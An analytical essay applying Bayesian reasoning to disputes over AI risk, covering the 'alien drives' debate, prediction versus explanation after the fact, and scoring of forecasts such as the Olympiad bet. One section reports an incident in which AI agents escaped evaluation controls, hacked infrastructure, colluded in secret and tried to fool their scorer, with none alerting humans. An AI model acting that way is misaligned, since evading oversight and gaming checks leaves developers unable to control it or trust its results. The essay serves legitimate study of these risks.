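The supplement says these cases look just like what an "alien drives" theory predicts, and quite unlike what would follow if it were easy to make AI nice. Barnett and colleagues say the cases support the opposite conclusion. They note that Hitler was a real person, and they find every case more consistent with human drives than with alien ones. They add that such behaviour is rare.

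The two sides are comparing "alien drives" with different rivals. Suppose, again for illustration, that a list like this had a probability of 0.7 under alien drives, 0.7 under human-like drives and 0.2 if AI were easy to make nice. It would favour alien drives over easy niceness by a factor of 3.5, but would not distinguish alien drives from human-like ones. Both sides can then be right about their own comparison. But the comparison with easy niceness is not enough to support the book's claim that these systems' preferences are alien as well as imperfect.

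Some of the supplement's other examples fit the human reading less well. Language systems left to talk to each other drift into gibberish. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box to "protect" them. S.K. adds GPT-4o's fixation on spirals, and says that hardly any human told not to avoid politically incorrect claims, as Grok was, would respond by playing Hitler.

It also isn't clear how reassuring human drives in an AI would be. Barnett and his co-authors argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans, as Yudkowsky and Soares seem to, should accept superintelligent AI that is morally similar to them. S.K. answers that aligning such systems might then be as hard as keeping a nation from embracing Nazism, and that a single brilliant human, unlike an AI, couldn't destroy civilisation and rebuild it alone. So even if the evidence clearly favoured the human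 reading, that would remove one argument for H without showing that H is false.

### What the defenders say about motives

Yudkowsky and Soares don't appear to have answered the essay directly, but Yudkowsky had addressed the same charge in a March 2024 dialogue, *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*. It imagines a salesman for a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money. The salesman points out that everyone who withdrew their money after two years got back 144% of it. He regards this as an observation and any doubt about the future as mere theory. His opponent replies that predicting future payments from past ones requires a theory connecting them. Honest investment and fraud both predict the early payments. Nobody has observed either "honest" or "scheming", so neither is the more empirical guess.

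The salesman then calls the suspicion unfalsifiable, because his opponent won't commit to the scheme collapsing within two years. The opponent compares this to a disagreement over a coin that one person thinks is fair and another thinks always lands heads. A single tail would refute the always-heads theory, while no single toss could refute the fair-coin theory, but that's no reason to believe every coin is biased.

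This is a good reply to anyone who treats falsifiability as a theory's only virtue, but the payments are still evidence. If a fraud has an even chance of surviving two years and an honest business is nearly certain to, payments that continue for two years favour honesty by a factor of about two. Good behaviour from AI should accumulate as evidence in the same way, unless the pessimist's theory also makes that behaviour practically certain.

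The dialogue and the cookies are the same argument applied to different cases. People trust the colleague because they know a lot about colleagues, and very few of them are poisoners. They distrust the fund because frauds that look like it are fairly common. People have no such experience of superintelligent AI, so each side has to say what kind of case it resembles, and why.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers to improve its score in training, to evolution. Natural selection "trained" humans to have children, yet humans invented birth control. Similarly, they expect gradient descent to leave a system with motives that only happened to fit the training conditions. Barnett and colleagues object that natural selection can change only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain, whereas gradient descent adjusts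 every number in the network. They think gradient descent is more like the way a brain learns, as when a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest reliably comes to condemn it too.

A reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that developers' control is no finer than evolution's, because they steer all those numbers with a simple scoring rule and a standard procedure, which would easily fit into DNA. I think this goes too far because it leaves out the training data, which developers choose and which contain far more information than a genome.

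But a large influence on behaviour is compatible with odd motives behind it, and neither analogy justifies setting P(A | H) near 0 or 1.

The supplement denies A most plainly in *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?* It accepts that companies can make chatbots behave well for most users, and asks what mechanism produces that behaviour and what that mechanism would lead a superintelligence to pursue. *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* adds that a system that acts nice 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice.

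*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* takes a middle position. It argues that the drives may be alien, but that it is somewhat reassuring how well today's good behaviour carries over to new situations. On this view, people don't have to know a system's motives as long as its good behaviour keeps carrying over. Assuming that it will is a weaker assumption than A and easier to test, though nobody can yet test it on systems powerful enough to take over.

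### One standard for good and bad behaviour

Anyone who says that good behaviour reveals little about motives has to be careful about citing bad behaviour as evidence of them, and the same applies to anyone who dismisses bad behaviour but cites good behaviour. Let F be the observation that a laboratory's agents do something seriously outside their authority. Suppose that F has a probability of 0.9 if H and A are true, 0.2 if the rival and A are true, and 0.4 under either hypothesis if A is false, and that Carla and Dan each give A the same credence under the rival as under H. Taken alone, F multiplies Carla's odds on H over the rival by 1.6 and Dan's by 3.9, so Carla, who hardly changed her view after seeing good behaviour, hardly changes it after the incident either.

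If they see the good behaviour first, they must carry forward what it taught them about A. Dan then moves towards H by a factor of about 3.0, and Carla by about 1.2. After both observations, each is slightly closer to the rival than at the start, Carla by a factor of 1.2 and Dan by 1.8. Someone who uses Carla's view of A for the good behaviour and Dan's for the bad ends up closer to H by a factor of 2.7. Someone who does the opposite ends up closer to the rival by a factor of 3.3. With these illustrative numbers, the two inconsistent readers are much further apart than the two consistent ones.

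One fair reason for treating the two kinds of behaviour differently is that companies train their systems to be pleasant, so misbehaviour that survives the training could be more revealing than politeness. Similarly, a shop assistant's rudeness on the job is more informative than a smile they are paid to give. Suppose an incident has a 20% chance of occurring in a given period if H is true and a 2% chance if it isn't. An incident then favours H by a factor of ten, while a period without one favours the rival by a factor of only about 1.2, so it would take about eleven quiet periods to cancel one incident.

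The excuse also fails where training rewarded the misbehaviour. A system that cheats because cheating earned it high scores shows the effects of its training, just as a polite one does.

Neither side in the dispute is fully consistent. On the same page of the supplement as the six cases, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that nobody knows how much today's systems will have in common with smarter-than-human ones, and that a new method could make the lessons useless. If so, the six cases become weaker evidence, and so does the good behaviour. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that language systems they had trained to write flawed code also began to praise the Nazis and misbehave in other ways. On another page of the supplement, *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call this a minor positive update, since training a system to be good in one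 respect might make it good in others. But they doubt that the "goodness" inside the system is real goodness, or that it drives the system.

Barnett and his co-authors treat AI systems' everyday good conduct as direct evidence about their motives. But they set aside how systems behave under jailbreaks, inputs designed to make them break their rules, because a superintelligence needn't be deployed among people trying to make it misbehave. Excluding jailbreaks for this reason is reasonable, but it commits them to taking unprovoked misbehaviour seriously.

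### The incident of July 2026

Such a case occurred eight months after their essay. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several of the company's systems got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet during cybersecurity evaluations in July. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software and data. OpenAI was running them with reduced safeguards, and it describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

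After six days at OpenAI, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported for METR in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about an automated scorer so that they could fool it. The agents already had a way to get the test answers, but believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) notes that OpenAI never ran that check. The first public explanation, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, was that a system had tried to cheat on a test by breaking into a company that might hold the answer key. Cotra writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she too had expected the agents to be looking for answer keys.

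People have read this finding in opposite ways. Cotra considers the incident far more severe than any earlier one on public record. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to communicate, and some 700 joined the attack. Some sacrificed their own tasks to help the group after other agents pressured them in what she calls "a very human way". She thinks another jump of this size could lead agents to keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company. By contrast, *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal* describes the agents as "inhumanly narrow", concerned only with what their grader would reward, and stresses that none of them told a human.

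When two careful readers describe the same events as "human" and "inhuman", we learn little from either label. The incident can't support either theory of drives until that theory's supporters say what it rules out. If human-like drives mean that a large group should contain at least one whistleblower, the silence of all the agents is evidence against such drives. That evidence may be weak, because the agents were copies of a few systems and so their choices were hardly independent. The sacrifices are hard to explain under a different theory, that each agent sought only its own score.

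OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* discusses the case under the heading of reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. It adds that persistence, a useful quality in an agent, can amplify misalignment. The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) objects to saying that the agents "wanted" anything, since nothing they did required loyalty or a fear of death. It compares them to a virus, which does complicated harm without feeling anything. This is a sound warning about vocabulary, but it isn't evidence against H, because a system can be hard to align, and dangerous, if its behaviour reliably heads towards the wrong result, whether or not it has feelings.

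The reward-hacking explanation also makes the incident less useful for distinguishing between the camps. Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking among the most plausible future risks, so they can say they expected this kind of incident. Yudkowsky and Soares can say that training once again produced something its designers hadn't intended. Neither had published a probability for an incident of this size, so readers have to estimate any likelihood ratio themselves. It should probably favour H somewhat, though a factor of ten would be hard to defend, because the critics had stressed how rare and correctable bad behaviour was, and hundreds of agents took part in this attack.

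The case also offers evidence for A. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* observes that the systems had been probing their surroundings and communicating more and more often during training, and that this "was not that hidden". Earlier behaviour gave warning of later behaviour, as A implies and as making AI safe by trial and error requires, but OpenAI didn't act on the warning in time. Cotra fears that later agents will hide their behaviour better, which would make A less true as systems improved.

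### When changing an assumption is fair

Le Verrier was entitled to assume an unseen planet, for reasons the philosopher Imre Lakatos explained in the 1970s. Lakatos thought scientists protect the core of a theory by adjusting auxiliary assumptions when predictions fail. He called a series of adjustments progressive if it leads to new predictions and some of them come true, and degenerating if it only accommodates facts that are already known. Assuming Neptune existed was progressive because it predicted where astronomers should look for the planet. Proposing Vulcan was reasonable for the same reason, but continuing to believe in it after decades of failed searches would only have protected the theory from the evidence.

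An assumption can also be justified by independent evidence, meaning evidence other than the observation that caused the trouble. In the formula, such evidence raises P(not-A | H) before anyone looks at E. Yudkowsky and Soares have some evidence of this kind. Companies plainly train their systems to seem friendly, and the supplement reports that ChatGPT will explain why nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions, and then encourage them. This is a good reason to distrust what systems say about themselves, but a weaker reason to ignore what they do, and the millions of ordinary uses that the critics cite are mostly examples of what systems do.

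Yudkowsky and Soares's assumption also implies a new prediction, that systems will behave badly under strange and high-pressure conditions. The July incident fits this prediction, but they weren't the only ones to make it. Another reader of the Mechanize essay recalls a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise riding away, so it rode in circles. For decades, researchers had expected systems to exploit their scoring rules. To earn more credit, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to say which failures should appear next if drives are alien, and which would surprise them.

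If the critics now answer that the agents were running with reduced safeguards, or that an evaluation isn't real life, they too should say what kind of misbehaviour, under what safeguards, would change their minds. Otherwise they are applying the principle that behaviour reveals motives only when the behaviour is good.

Some of this can be tested without waiting for superintelligence. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to find out whether such misbehaviour stems from particular training runs that rewarded it, and whether a developer's fixes address the cause. If OpenAI removed those rewards and the agents then stopped cheating even in settings nobody had trained them for, that would support the critics' claim that developers get what they train for, and would make good behaviour better evidence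 of good motives. If the cheating stopped only in the situations OpenAI had corrected and reappeared elsewhere in another form, Carla would have been right to give A just 0.3.

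## Predictions made beforehand and explanations given afterwards

Lakatos gave scientists credit for adjusting a theory only if the adjusted theory then predicted something new. Bayes' rule has no such condition, because the likelihood of an observation under a model is the same whichever came first. But supporters of every model of transformative AI can now explain AlphaGo and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language system, and few of them published a probability for either beforehand. Anyone comparing the models has to decide how much weight to give these explanations.

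### Why the order can matter

The economist John Maynard Keynes argued in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that evidence supports a hypothesis because of the logical relation between them, so it doesn't matter whether the hypothesis was proposed before or after the evidence was known. As logic, this is hard to fault. If two people hold the same theory and know the same facts, it would be strange for one to deserve more confidence because she thought of the theory a week earlier.

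In 2004 the philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober explained why people can still have good reason to trust predictions more. They imagine two scientists. Penny Predictor builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest. Annie Accommodator looks at all the data first and then builds a theory that fits. Annie may have overfitted, meaning her theory follows accidents in the data that won't happen again. Penny can't have fitted accidents in data she hadn't seen, so her success is evidence that she found a real pattern. But if a reader knows Annie took good precautions against overfitting, Penny loses most of her advantage.

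Suppose a reader thinks a forecaster is equally likely to have found a real pattern or to have overfitted. Suppose also, for illustration, that a theory based on a real pattern predicts the next result correctly 80% of the time, and an overfitted theory 20% of the time. A correct prediction then raises the odds of a real pattern from even to four to one. If the forecaster had seen the result before she built her theory, the theory would have fitted it in either case, so the odds would stay about even. The logical relation between the theory and the result is the same whether she saw the result first or not, but if she did, the reader learns nothing from the fit about how good she is at building theories.

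The philosopher Clark Glymour raised a different difficulty in 1980, now known as the problem of old evidence. If a person already knows E, her probability for E is 1, and so is her probability for E given any model. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(M | E) = P(M) × 1 / 1 = P(M)

Taken literally, this means that a known fact can never support a new theory. Yet physicists count Mercury's orbit among the best early evidence for general relativity, although astronomers had known about its discrepancy with Newtonian theory for more than fifty years before Einstein explained it.

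One answer is to ask what probability the person would have given E if she hadn't known it. Another, which Daniel Garber developed in 1983, is that Einstein learned something new in 1915, namely that his equations implied the orbit he already knew. Both answers work well for Mercury because Einstein had no number he could adjust to fit the orbit, and any physicist can repeat the calculation.

Explanations given afterwards work less well as evidence for models of AI. Nobody can calculate the probability of GPT-3 from the claim that self-improvement has a threshold, so someone has to judge how likely GPT-3 would be if the claim were true. That judgement may change once they know what happened. Someone who would have said 0.2 beforehand and sincerely says 0.6 afterwards overstates the likelihood by a factor of three.

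Timing therefore matters when supporters can adjust a model or have to use judgement to derive predictions from it, and when someone has picked a success from many attempts. It matters very little when the derivation is fixed and anyone can check it.

### Ngo asks for a prediction

In a late 2021 argument with Yudkowsky, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, asked what expected utility theory had successfully predicted. The theory holds that a capable agent weighs each possible outcome by its probability and by how much the agent wants it. Yudkowsky's expectations about powerful AI rest partly on this theory.

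Yudkowsky answered that there wasn't much to show, because people usually know the theory's predictions already from common sense. He compared it with evolutionary psychology, which implies that humans will enjoy orgasms. A sceptic won't count this prediction because it is too obvious, even though no other theory of the mind specifically implies it. Yudkowsky thought such a sceptic had no sense of how different the world could have been, since organisms might have wanted to roll down hills instead. This is the first answer to Glymour's problem, which is to imagine not knowing the fact.

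Ngo agreed that old facts count as evidence, but he doubted that Yudkowsky had correctly derived them from his theory. People have often overestimated how well a beautiful theory fits the data they have collected, and Ngo considered advance predictions almost the only reliable protection against this. He also said that people can claim that any theory fits the past. Yudkowsky replied that this is true only when fallible people derive the theory's predictions incorrectly. Ngo pointed out that they were disputing whether Yudkowsky had derived his own predictions correctly.

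Yudkowsky also made a practical reply, that there are only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and humans, and everyone has seen the results of both. He argued that anyone who refuses to reason from them will still forecast AI, using some other, unstated theory. He noted that superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on world events, forecast without any clearly stated theory. But others trust superforecasters because of those records, and Ngo was asking for a record.

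Ngo's caution about derivations seems right, and Yudkowsky's examples also have a simpler weakness. He predicted that people want some things more than others, and that people will look for ways around a regulation that stops them from making money. Christiano, Narayanan and Kapoor would all agree. Every model gives these facts a probability close to 1, whether they are old or new, so they don't change the odds between the models.

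In a later conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky how strongly GPT-3 counted in favour of Christiano's view. Yudkowsky conceded that it was some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, which he thought was close to Christiano's. Amodei expected neural networks to keep improving as developers made them larger, and he seemed to have made "something like an advance prediction" about GPT-3. But Yudkowsky still didn't believe that a network of the same design with 300 trillion adjustable numbers, trained on 10 trillion samples, would match a human.

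Ngo remembered that Christiano had also been optimistic about language systems in the summer of 2018. If Ngo's memory is right, Christiano's model deserves as much credit as Amodei's. But readers have less reason to give it that credit, because they can't check how confident Christiano was. Yudkowsky made this point to Christiano in another exchange, telling him that it wasn't enough to be unsurprised by GPT-3 in retrospect. Yudkowsky had resisted a similar standard when Ngo applied it to him.

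When Yudkowsky was asked what he had predicted between 2008 and 2015 about AI's abilities before AGI, he couldn't think of anything in particular. He said that on his model he isn't supposed to know such things without "a rare flash of predictability". Ngo did make a forecast during the conversation, that AI would be able to do mathematics with relatively shallow thinking, as it had with Go. Yudkowsky had the same sense, so AI's later success in mathematics gives both men some credit and doesn't help anyone choose between their views.

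### Theories that forbid

Yudkowsky had already defended this way of forecasting during his debate with Hanson. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008), he writes that he tries to ask whether a possibility is allowed or prohibited, rather than what will happen. He expects few things to be prohibited, because the future is hard to predict. He also prefers several separate arguments for a conclusion to one detailed story, since only one of the arguments needs to be right.

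The essay calls some of the resulting claims "antipredictions", because they sound bold but only rule out a small range of answers that people find familiar. Examples are "You won't win the lottery" and "Aliens won't have a sense of humour", since few of the minds that could exist would have one. Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to takeoff. He supposed that an AI system running on processors of two billion cycles a second would improve itself explosively in fewer than 10<sup>15</sup> sequential steps (about six days) or more than 10<sup>19</sup> (about 160 years), because the range between them is a fairly small target. By this reasoning, a takeoff lasting a few years, which sounds moderate to most people, would be a coincidence.

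He called this a naive version of the argument. It depends on treating every power of ten as about equally likely, and it assumes that nothing favours the middle of the range. Carl Shulman, a commenter, questioned the second assumption in the case of humour, since many kinds of minds may develop a useful trait and humans are likely to have a good share of such traits. Christiano could say something similar about takeoff. People fund AI research, build the data centres and decide when to use the systems, which takes months or years, so a takeoff lasting years isn't a coincidence on his model.

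People can also be wrong about what is prohibited. Yudkowsky suggested testing the strength of a belief by asking how indignant one would be if events contradicted it, and gave the example of banks charging negative interest on loans. A reader replied that this had just happened, at least briefly.

People can still bet on a theory that rules out some outcomes. Another commenter on the essay, using the name Unknown, predicted that someone would build a superintelligent AI without paying any attention to making it friendly, and that the world wouldn't end. Yudkowsky accepted $10 and promised to pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if that happened. Purely as a gamble, Yudkowsky's side of the bet is worth taking for anyone who gives the event less than a 1% chance.

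But the person who is right may wait a very long time to win such a bet. Christiano later offered Yudkowsky one on economic growth, giving a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045. If Yudkowsky gave this, say, a 1% chance, such growth would favour Christiano by a factor of 25, while reaching 2045 without it would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of only 1.3. Christiano admitted that Yudkowsky would find it hard to win earlier unless the world was about to end.

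A forecaster who names no measure beforehand also lets anyone choose one afterwards. When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed AlphaGo in September 2021, Christiano compared it with a graph of earlier Go programs' progress. Yudkowsky worried that somebody had searched for a measure that made the jump seem predictable. Christiano replied that the graph dated from 2014, so nobody could have drawn it to fit AlphaGo.

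He first put AlphaZero, AlphaGo's more general successor, about five or six years ahead of the trend. Then he recalculated using Elo points, which are used to rate chess and Go players. AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, and programs had been gaining about 200 a year, so it had made 16 years' progress in about five. After allowing for its extra computing power and some exaggeration in the ratings, he put it about ten years ahead. This was a bigger jump than he had first estimated, and it favours Yudkowsky's picture of sudden jumps. He still thought such jumps became much rarer as a technology grew into an industry, and asked for a prediction about AI that would come true before the end. Yudkowsky said he was "straight-up expecting AGI to be different", but didn't say what to look for beforehand.

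### Scoring the 2008 debate

The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, whose record covers 2008 to 2013 and runs to about 700 pages, is one of the few old disputes about takeoff that is long enough to score. In 2023 a contributor to the forum LessWrong searched it for claims that later events had tested, and asked for each one whether someone who had believed Hanson would have been more surprised by the following years than someone who had believed Yudkowsky.

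| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Scorer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a database of facts that people entered by hand, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Would AI arrive before emulations, software copies of scanned human brains? | Probably not | Probably | Yudkowsky, slightly, since both were very unsure |
| Would AI systems easily share what they had learned? | Yes | No | Hanson |
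| Would improvements to one system carry over to others? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Would progress depend mainly on better algorithms? | No, computing power and content would matter more | Yes | Hanson |
| Would AI need the knowledge humans have accumulated? | Yes | Much less | Too unclear to call |
| Would a few large insights be enough? | No | Yes | Too unclear to call |

The scorer concluded that Hanson probably did a little better overall, but accepted that readers who weighted the topics differently could arrive at anything from a draw to a clear win for Hanson. Yudkowsky did worst on computing power. He had guessed that a 2008 desktop, or perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human's.

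Several readers disputed the scoring. One would have scored the question about shared learning in Yudkowsky's favour, because developers mostly train each new system from scratch and reuse surprisingly little of the old one. Others cited published cases in which researchers had merged two networks by averaging their internal numbers, but this usually requires the networks to have a common starting point. Another reader suggested that if researchers in 2008 had been given today's algorithms, they might have made a lot of progress with the computing power they already had, and would have known what to build next. A third thought that Hanson's admiration for Cyc implied that deep learning couldn't work at all, which would be a much larger mistake than backing one bad project.

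The verdict may still be right despite these objections, but it depends heavily on deciding, fifteen years later, what each man had meant. Another reader remarked that if people seriously disagree about how a prediction turned out after its time has passed, it may have been astrology all along. Relying on the participants' memories is no safer. Yudkowsky has said that he argued in the debate that humans design cars without a part of the brain for car design, so a simple general system might do the same. The scorer searched the record for this argument and found only looser claims about generality.

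Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021 that his arguments about self-improvement weren't false, but that he had missed the more boring possibility that people would make progress just by using thousands of specialised chips on a problem. He described his argument as correct but about the wrong subject. Ngo answered that it had relied on the unstated premise that nothing else would make self-improvement less relevant, and that adding this premise made the argument incorrect. Yudkowsky agreed, and said he had learned to state such premises explicitly.

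The scorer at least used a whole document, which limited the opportunity to pick examples. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* instead lists predictions by Yudkowsky that its writer considers dramatic and overconfident, and acknowledges that a fuller survey would give a better impression of him. Someone who gets 180 of 200 forecasts right will still supply twenty failures for a list like this. The list can show that Yudkowsky has sometimes been badly overconfident, but not how often.

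The 2008 record counts somewhat against a takeoff in which a single project pulls ahead because of a secret insight, since improvements have spread quickly between companies and have needed enormous amounts of computing power. Christiano's model, *AI 2027* and the normal-technology view are all compatible with both facts, so the record weakens Yudkowsky's model relative to those three but doesn't favor any one of them over the others.

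### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found a disagreement to which they could attach probabilities and a date. It was about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest in which the world's best school-age mathematicians attempt six problems. In November 2021, Christiano first gave AI about a 1% chance of winning gold by 2024. He then looked through ten past papers and found that some years were easier for a machine than he remembered. He raised his estimate to 8% for gold in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025, and gave a 4% chance of AI solving the hardest problem in any of them. Yudkowsky gave gold at least a 16% chance.

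Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He invited Yudkowsky to give a probability higher than 16%, which would have earned Yudkowsky more credit if AI succeeded and lost him more if it failed. In the end Christiano treated the forecast as exactly 16%. The table shows how much each result would shift the view of a reader who had considered the two forecasters equally reliable.

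| Result by 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Likelihood ratio | Bits | Weight on Yudkowsky afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 0.08 | 0.16 | 2 towards Yudkowsky | 1 | 67% |
| No gold | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.1 towards Christiano | about 1/8 | 48% |

The reader's probability of gold was 12%, halfway between the two forecasts. She therefore had a 12% chance of moving about 17 points towards Yudkowsky and an 88% chance of moving about 2 points away, so her expected shift was zero.

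In July 2025, Google and OpenAI announced that their experimental systems had each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. According to the table, this result should double Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's.

Christiano had also said in advance that gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which takes the odds from 1:3 to 2:3. This is also a factor of two, but it applies to when AI will arrive rather than to who forecasts better. Combined with his 8% probability of gold, it implies that he gave gold a 12.8% chance if transformative AI was coming by 2040 and a 6.4% chance if it wasn't. To be consistent, he should also have lowered his 25% by about 1.3 points if no system won gold. He expected gold to raise his probability of a hard (sudden) takeoff from 30% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by about 2.3.

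He added that if AI won gold in only some of the years and didn't solve the hardest problems, he would update in the same direction but somewhat less. That is what happened. In 2025 his rule for picking the hardest problem selected the sixth, which neither system solved. The 40% and 50% are therefore upper limits on what he had committed to.

### How much the medal was worth

Christiano first wrote that if Yudkowsky won their bet, Yudkowsky's weight should double, but he moved the remark to a footnote after a commenter objected. The commenter would have multiplied Yudkowsky's weight by only about 1.05 (about 0.07 bits) if Yudkowsky won, and Christiano's by 1.005 if Christiano won. Christiano largely agreed, explaining that the bet compared a few hours' thought by each man, while readers want to know whose model is right. Neither had thought carefully about the question, and other evidence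 about their judgement wasn't independent of it.

The forecasts were only loosely connected to the models. After a month of studying olympiad problems, a careful supporter of Christiano's model might have put the chance of gold at 15%, and a careful supporter of Yudkowsky's model might have put it at 16%. With these illustrative figures, gold favours Yudkowsky's model by a factor of about 1.07, close to the commenter's estimate.

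Other forecasts suggest the same thing. In late 2021, the forecasting site Metaculus gave AI about an 8% chance of success by 2025, with a median date of 2039. Christiano's figure matched that forecast, so his error doesn't point to anything peculiar to his model. A commenter who thought most deep-learning researchers would go higher than 16% was ready to take Yudkowsky's side of the bet, but for different reasons from his. One participant in a prediction market on the question reported betting its price down from 58% to 40%. A forecaster who copied that 40% would have given the actual outcome 2.5 times the probability Yudkowsky did and five times the probability Christiano did, without any theory of takeoff.

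Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives another reason for restraint. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates olympiad problems for difficulty on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is "brutal". The systems solved the five problems rated between 5 and 25 but not the sixth, which was rated 50. Google had already announced in May that one of its systems had solved a problem rated 30, and AlphaProof, an earlier Google system, had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The exam was unusually lopsided, with no problem rated between 25 and 50, so it could not show whether the new systems would have done better on problems in that range. Epoch AI credited them with greater reliability, because they solved all five without a logical gap and could submit only one answer to each.

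This doesn't contradict Christiano's plan to make a substantial update. He was asking how much gold would add to what he knew in early 2022, while Epoch was asking how much it added to what people knew in June 2025. AlphaProof had solved four of the six problems in 2024, which made gold in 2025 much more likely. A reader who raised her odds in 2024 had already made part of the update, and would count that part twice if she applied the full factor in July 2025.

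Readers disagreed about whether the result satisfied the terms, which included exam conditions and a system built before the contest. One wrote in July 2025 that it didn't yet seem to count, while another thought it met Yudkowsky's original wording, which required only that the technical capability exist by the end of 2025. The market rose to 93%. A reader later reported on the page that the market had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming", which suggests that Christiano accepted the result. He and Yudkowsky had staked only their credit as forecasters, not money.

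The medal is still weak evidence about which model of takeoff is right. Christiano warned beforehand that the bet barely tested whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had worked on theorem proving. He said it barely tested the use of trends either, because there was hardly a trend to extrapolate. He and Yudkowsky also favoured similar methods. These caveats are in tension with his plan to raise his probability of hard takeoff to 50% if an AI won gold. He reasoned that gold would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit AI more than the slow, smooth growth of machine learning does. But a neglected field can move quickly once large companies notice it, as he had already said of Go.

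One reader who came back to the page at the end had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were". The result is better evidence that powerful AI will come early than that it will come suddenly. It is almost no evidence for or against the normal-technology view, which is about adoption.

### Graded scenarios and expert panels

The *AI 2027* forecasters judged that progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace their scenario had predicted, and later said "more like 75%". At 65%, a milestone that the scenario places 24 months away would take about 37 months, and at 75% it would take 32.

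Whether this result favours *AI 2027* depends on the model it is compared with. Suppose, for illustration, that *AI 2027* gave a probability of 0.35 to a pace between half and nine-tenths of its central forecast, while a model in which earlier trends continued gave it 0.5 and one in which machine learning was about to stall gave it 0.05. The result would then favour the trend model over *AI 2027* by a factor of 1.4, and *AI 2027* over the stall model by a factor of seven. The forecasters' original 65% and revised 75% both fall between half and nine-tenths, so the revision changes neither factor.

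The same grade does little to help choose between *AI 2027* and the normal-technology view, because Narayanan and Kapoor didn't publish comparable figures for 2025. METR's findings at Anthropic are more relevant, since they concern the acceleration that comes later in the scenario. If that acceleration is ahead of schedule, as one commentary suggested, then progress was behind the scenario on its early milestones and ahead of it on a later one. Averaging the two would hide the acceleration, which is what the camps disagree about.

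Expert panels have made the opposite error. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly collects forecasts from AI experts and superforecasters, wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark performance suggests its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to expect scores above the panel's median forecast the next time it predicts a benchmark result.

But early results can exaggerate this kind of error when the question asks for a date. Suppose a panel's median date for each of ten milestones is 2035, and that these dates are exactly right on average. Any milestone reached by 2027 will have come early, so it will make the panel look too cautious. Questions that ask for a score on a fixed date don't have this bias, because they resolve whether progress is fast or slow. A fair grading of date questions would also count the milestones that haven't been reached,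 each of which is slight evidence that the panel wasn't too cautious.

A panel whose benchmark forecasts are too cautious may also be too cautious about when AI will transform the economy, but only if the same mistake causes both errors. If the experts underestimate how fast AI systems improve, both forecasts should be less cautious. But if they are right that people will adopt AI slowly, their economic forecasts could be accurate even while their benchmark forecasts keep failing, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

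## Adding up related observations and ruled-out possibilities

An expert panel that underestimates ten benchmark scores may have made ten separate mistakes, or one mistake that affected all ten forecasts. If it made one mistake, the tenth score adds very little evidence beyond the first, and multiplying ten likelihood ratios together would greatly overstate the case against the panel.

The ratios multiply only when the observations are independent given each model. This means that someone who assumed the model was true would learn nothing about the second observation from the first. Otherwise the second ratio has to allow for the first observation. For a hypothesis H, a rival R and observations E1 and E2:

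P(E1, E2 | H) / P(E1, E2 | R) = [P(E1 | H) / P(E1 | R)] × [P(E2 | H, E1) / P(E2 | R, E1)]

The last bracket compares how likely E2 is under H and under R for someone who already knows that E1 happened.

### One surprise counted five times

*Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* gives an example from AI. Developers shape the behaviour of language systems partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a system's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Suppose some model of AI implied that RLHF would hardly work on a system as large as GPT-4. RLHF does work on GPT-4, so that model becomes less plausible. Researchers can also steer such systems with LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added numbers instead of the whole network, and activation engineering, which alters the signals inside the network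 while it runs. Anyone who knows that RLHF works should expect these techniques to work too, under almost any model of AI. Later steering papers therefore shouldn't count against the first model again, even if supporters of a rival model predicted the techniques by name.

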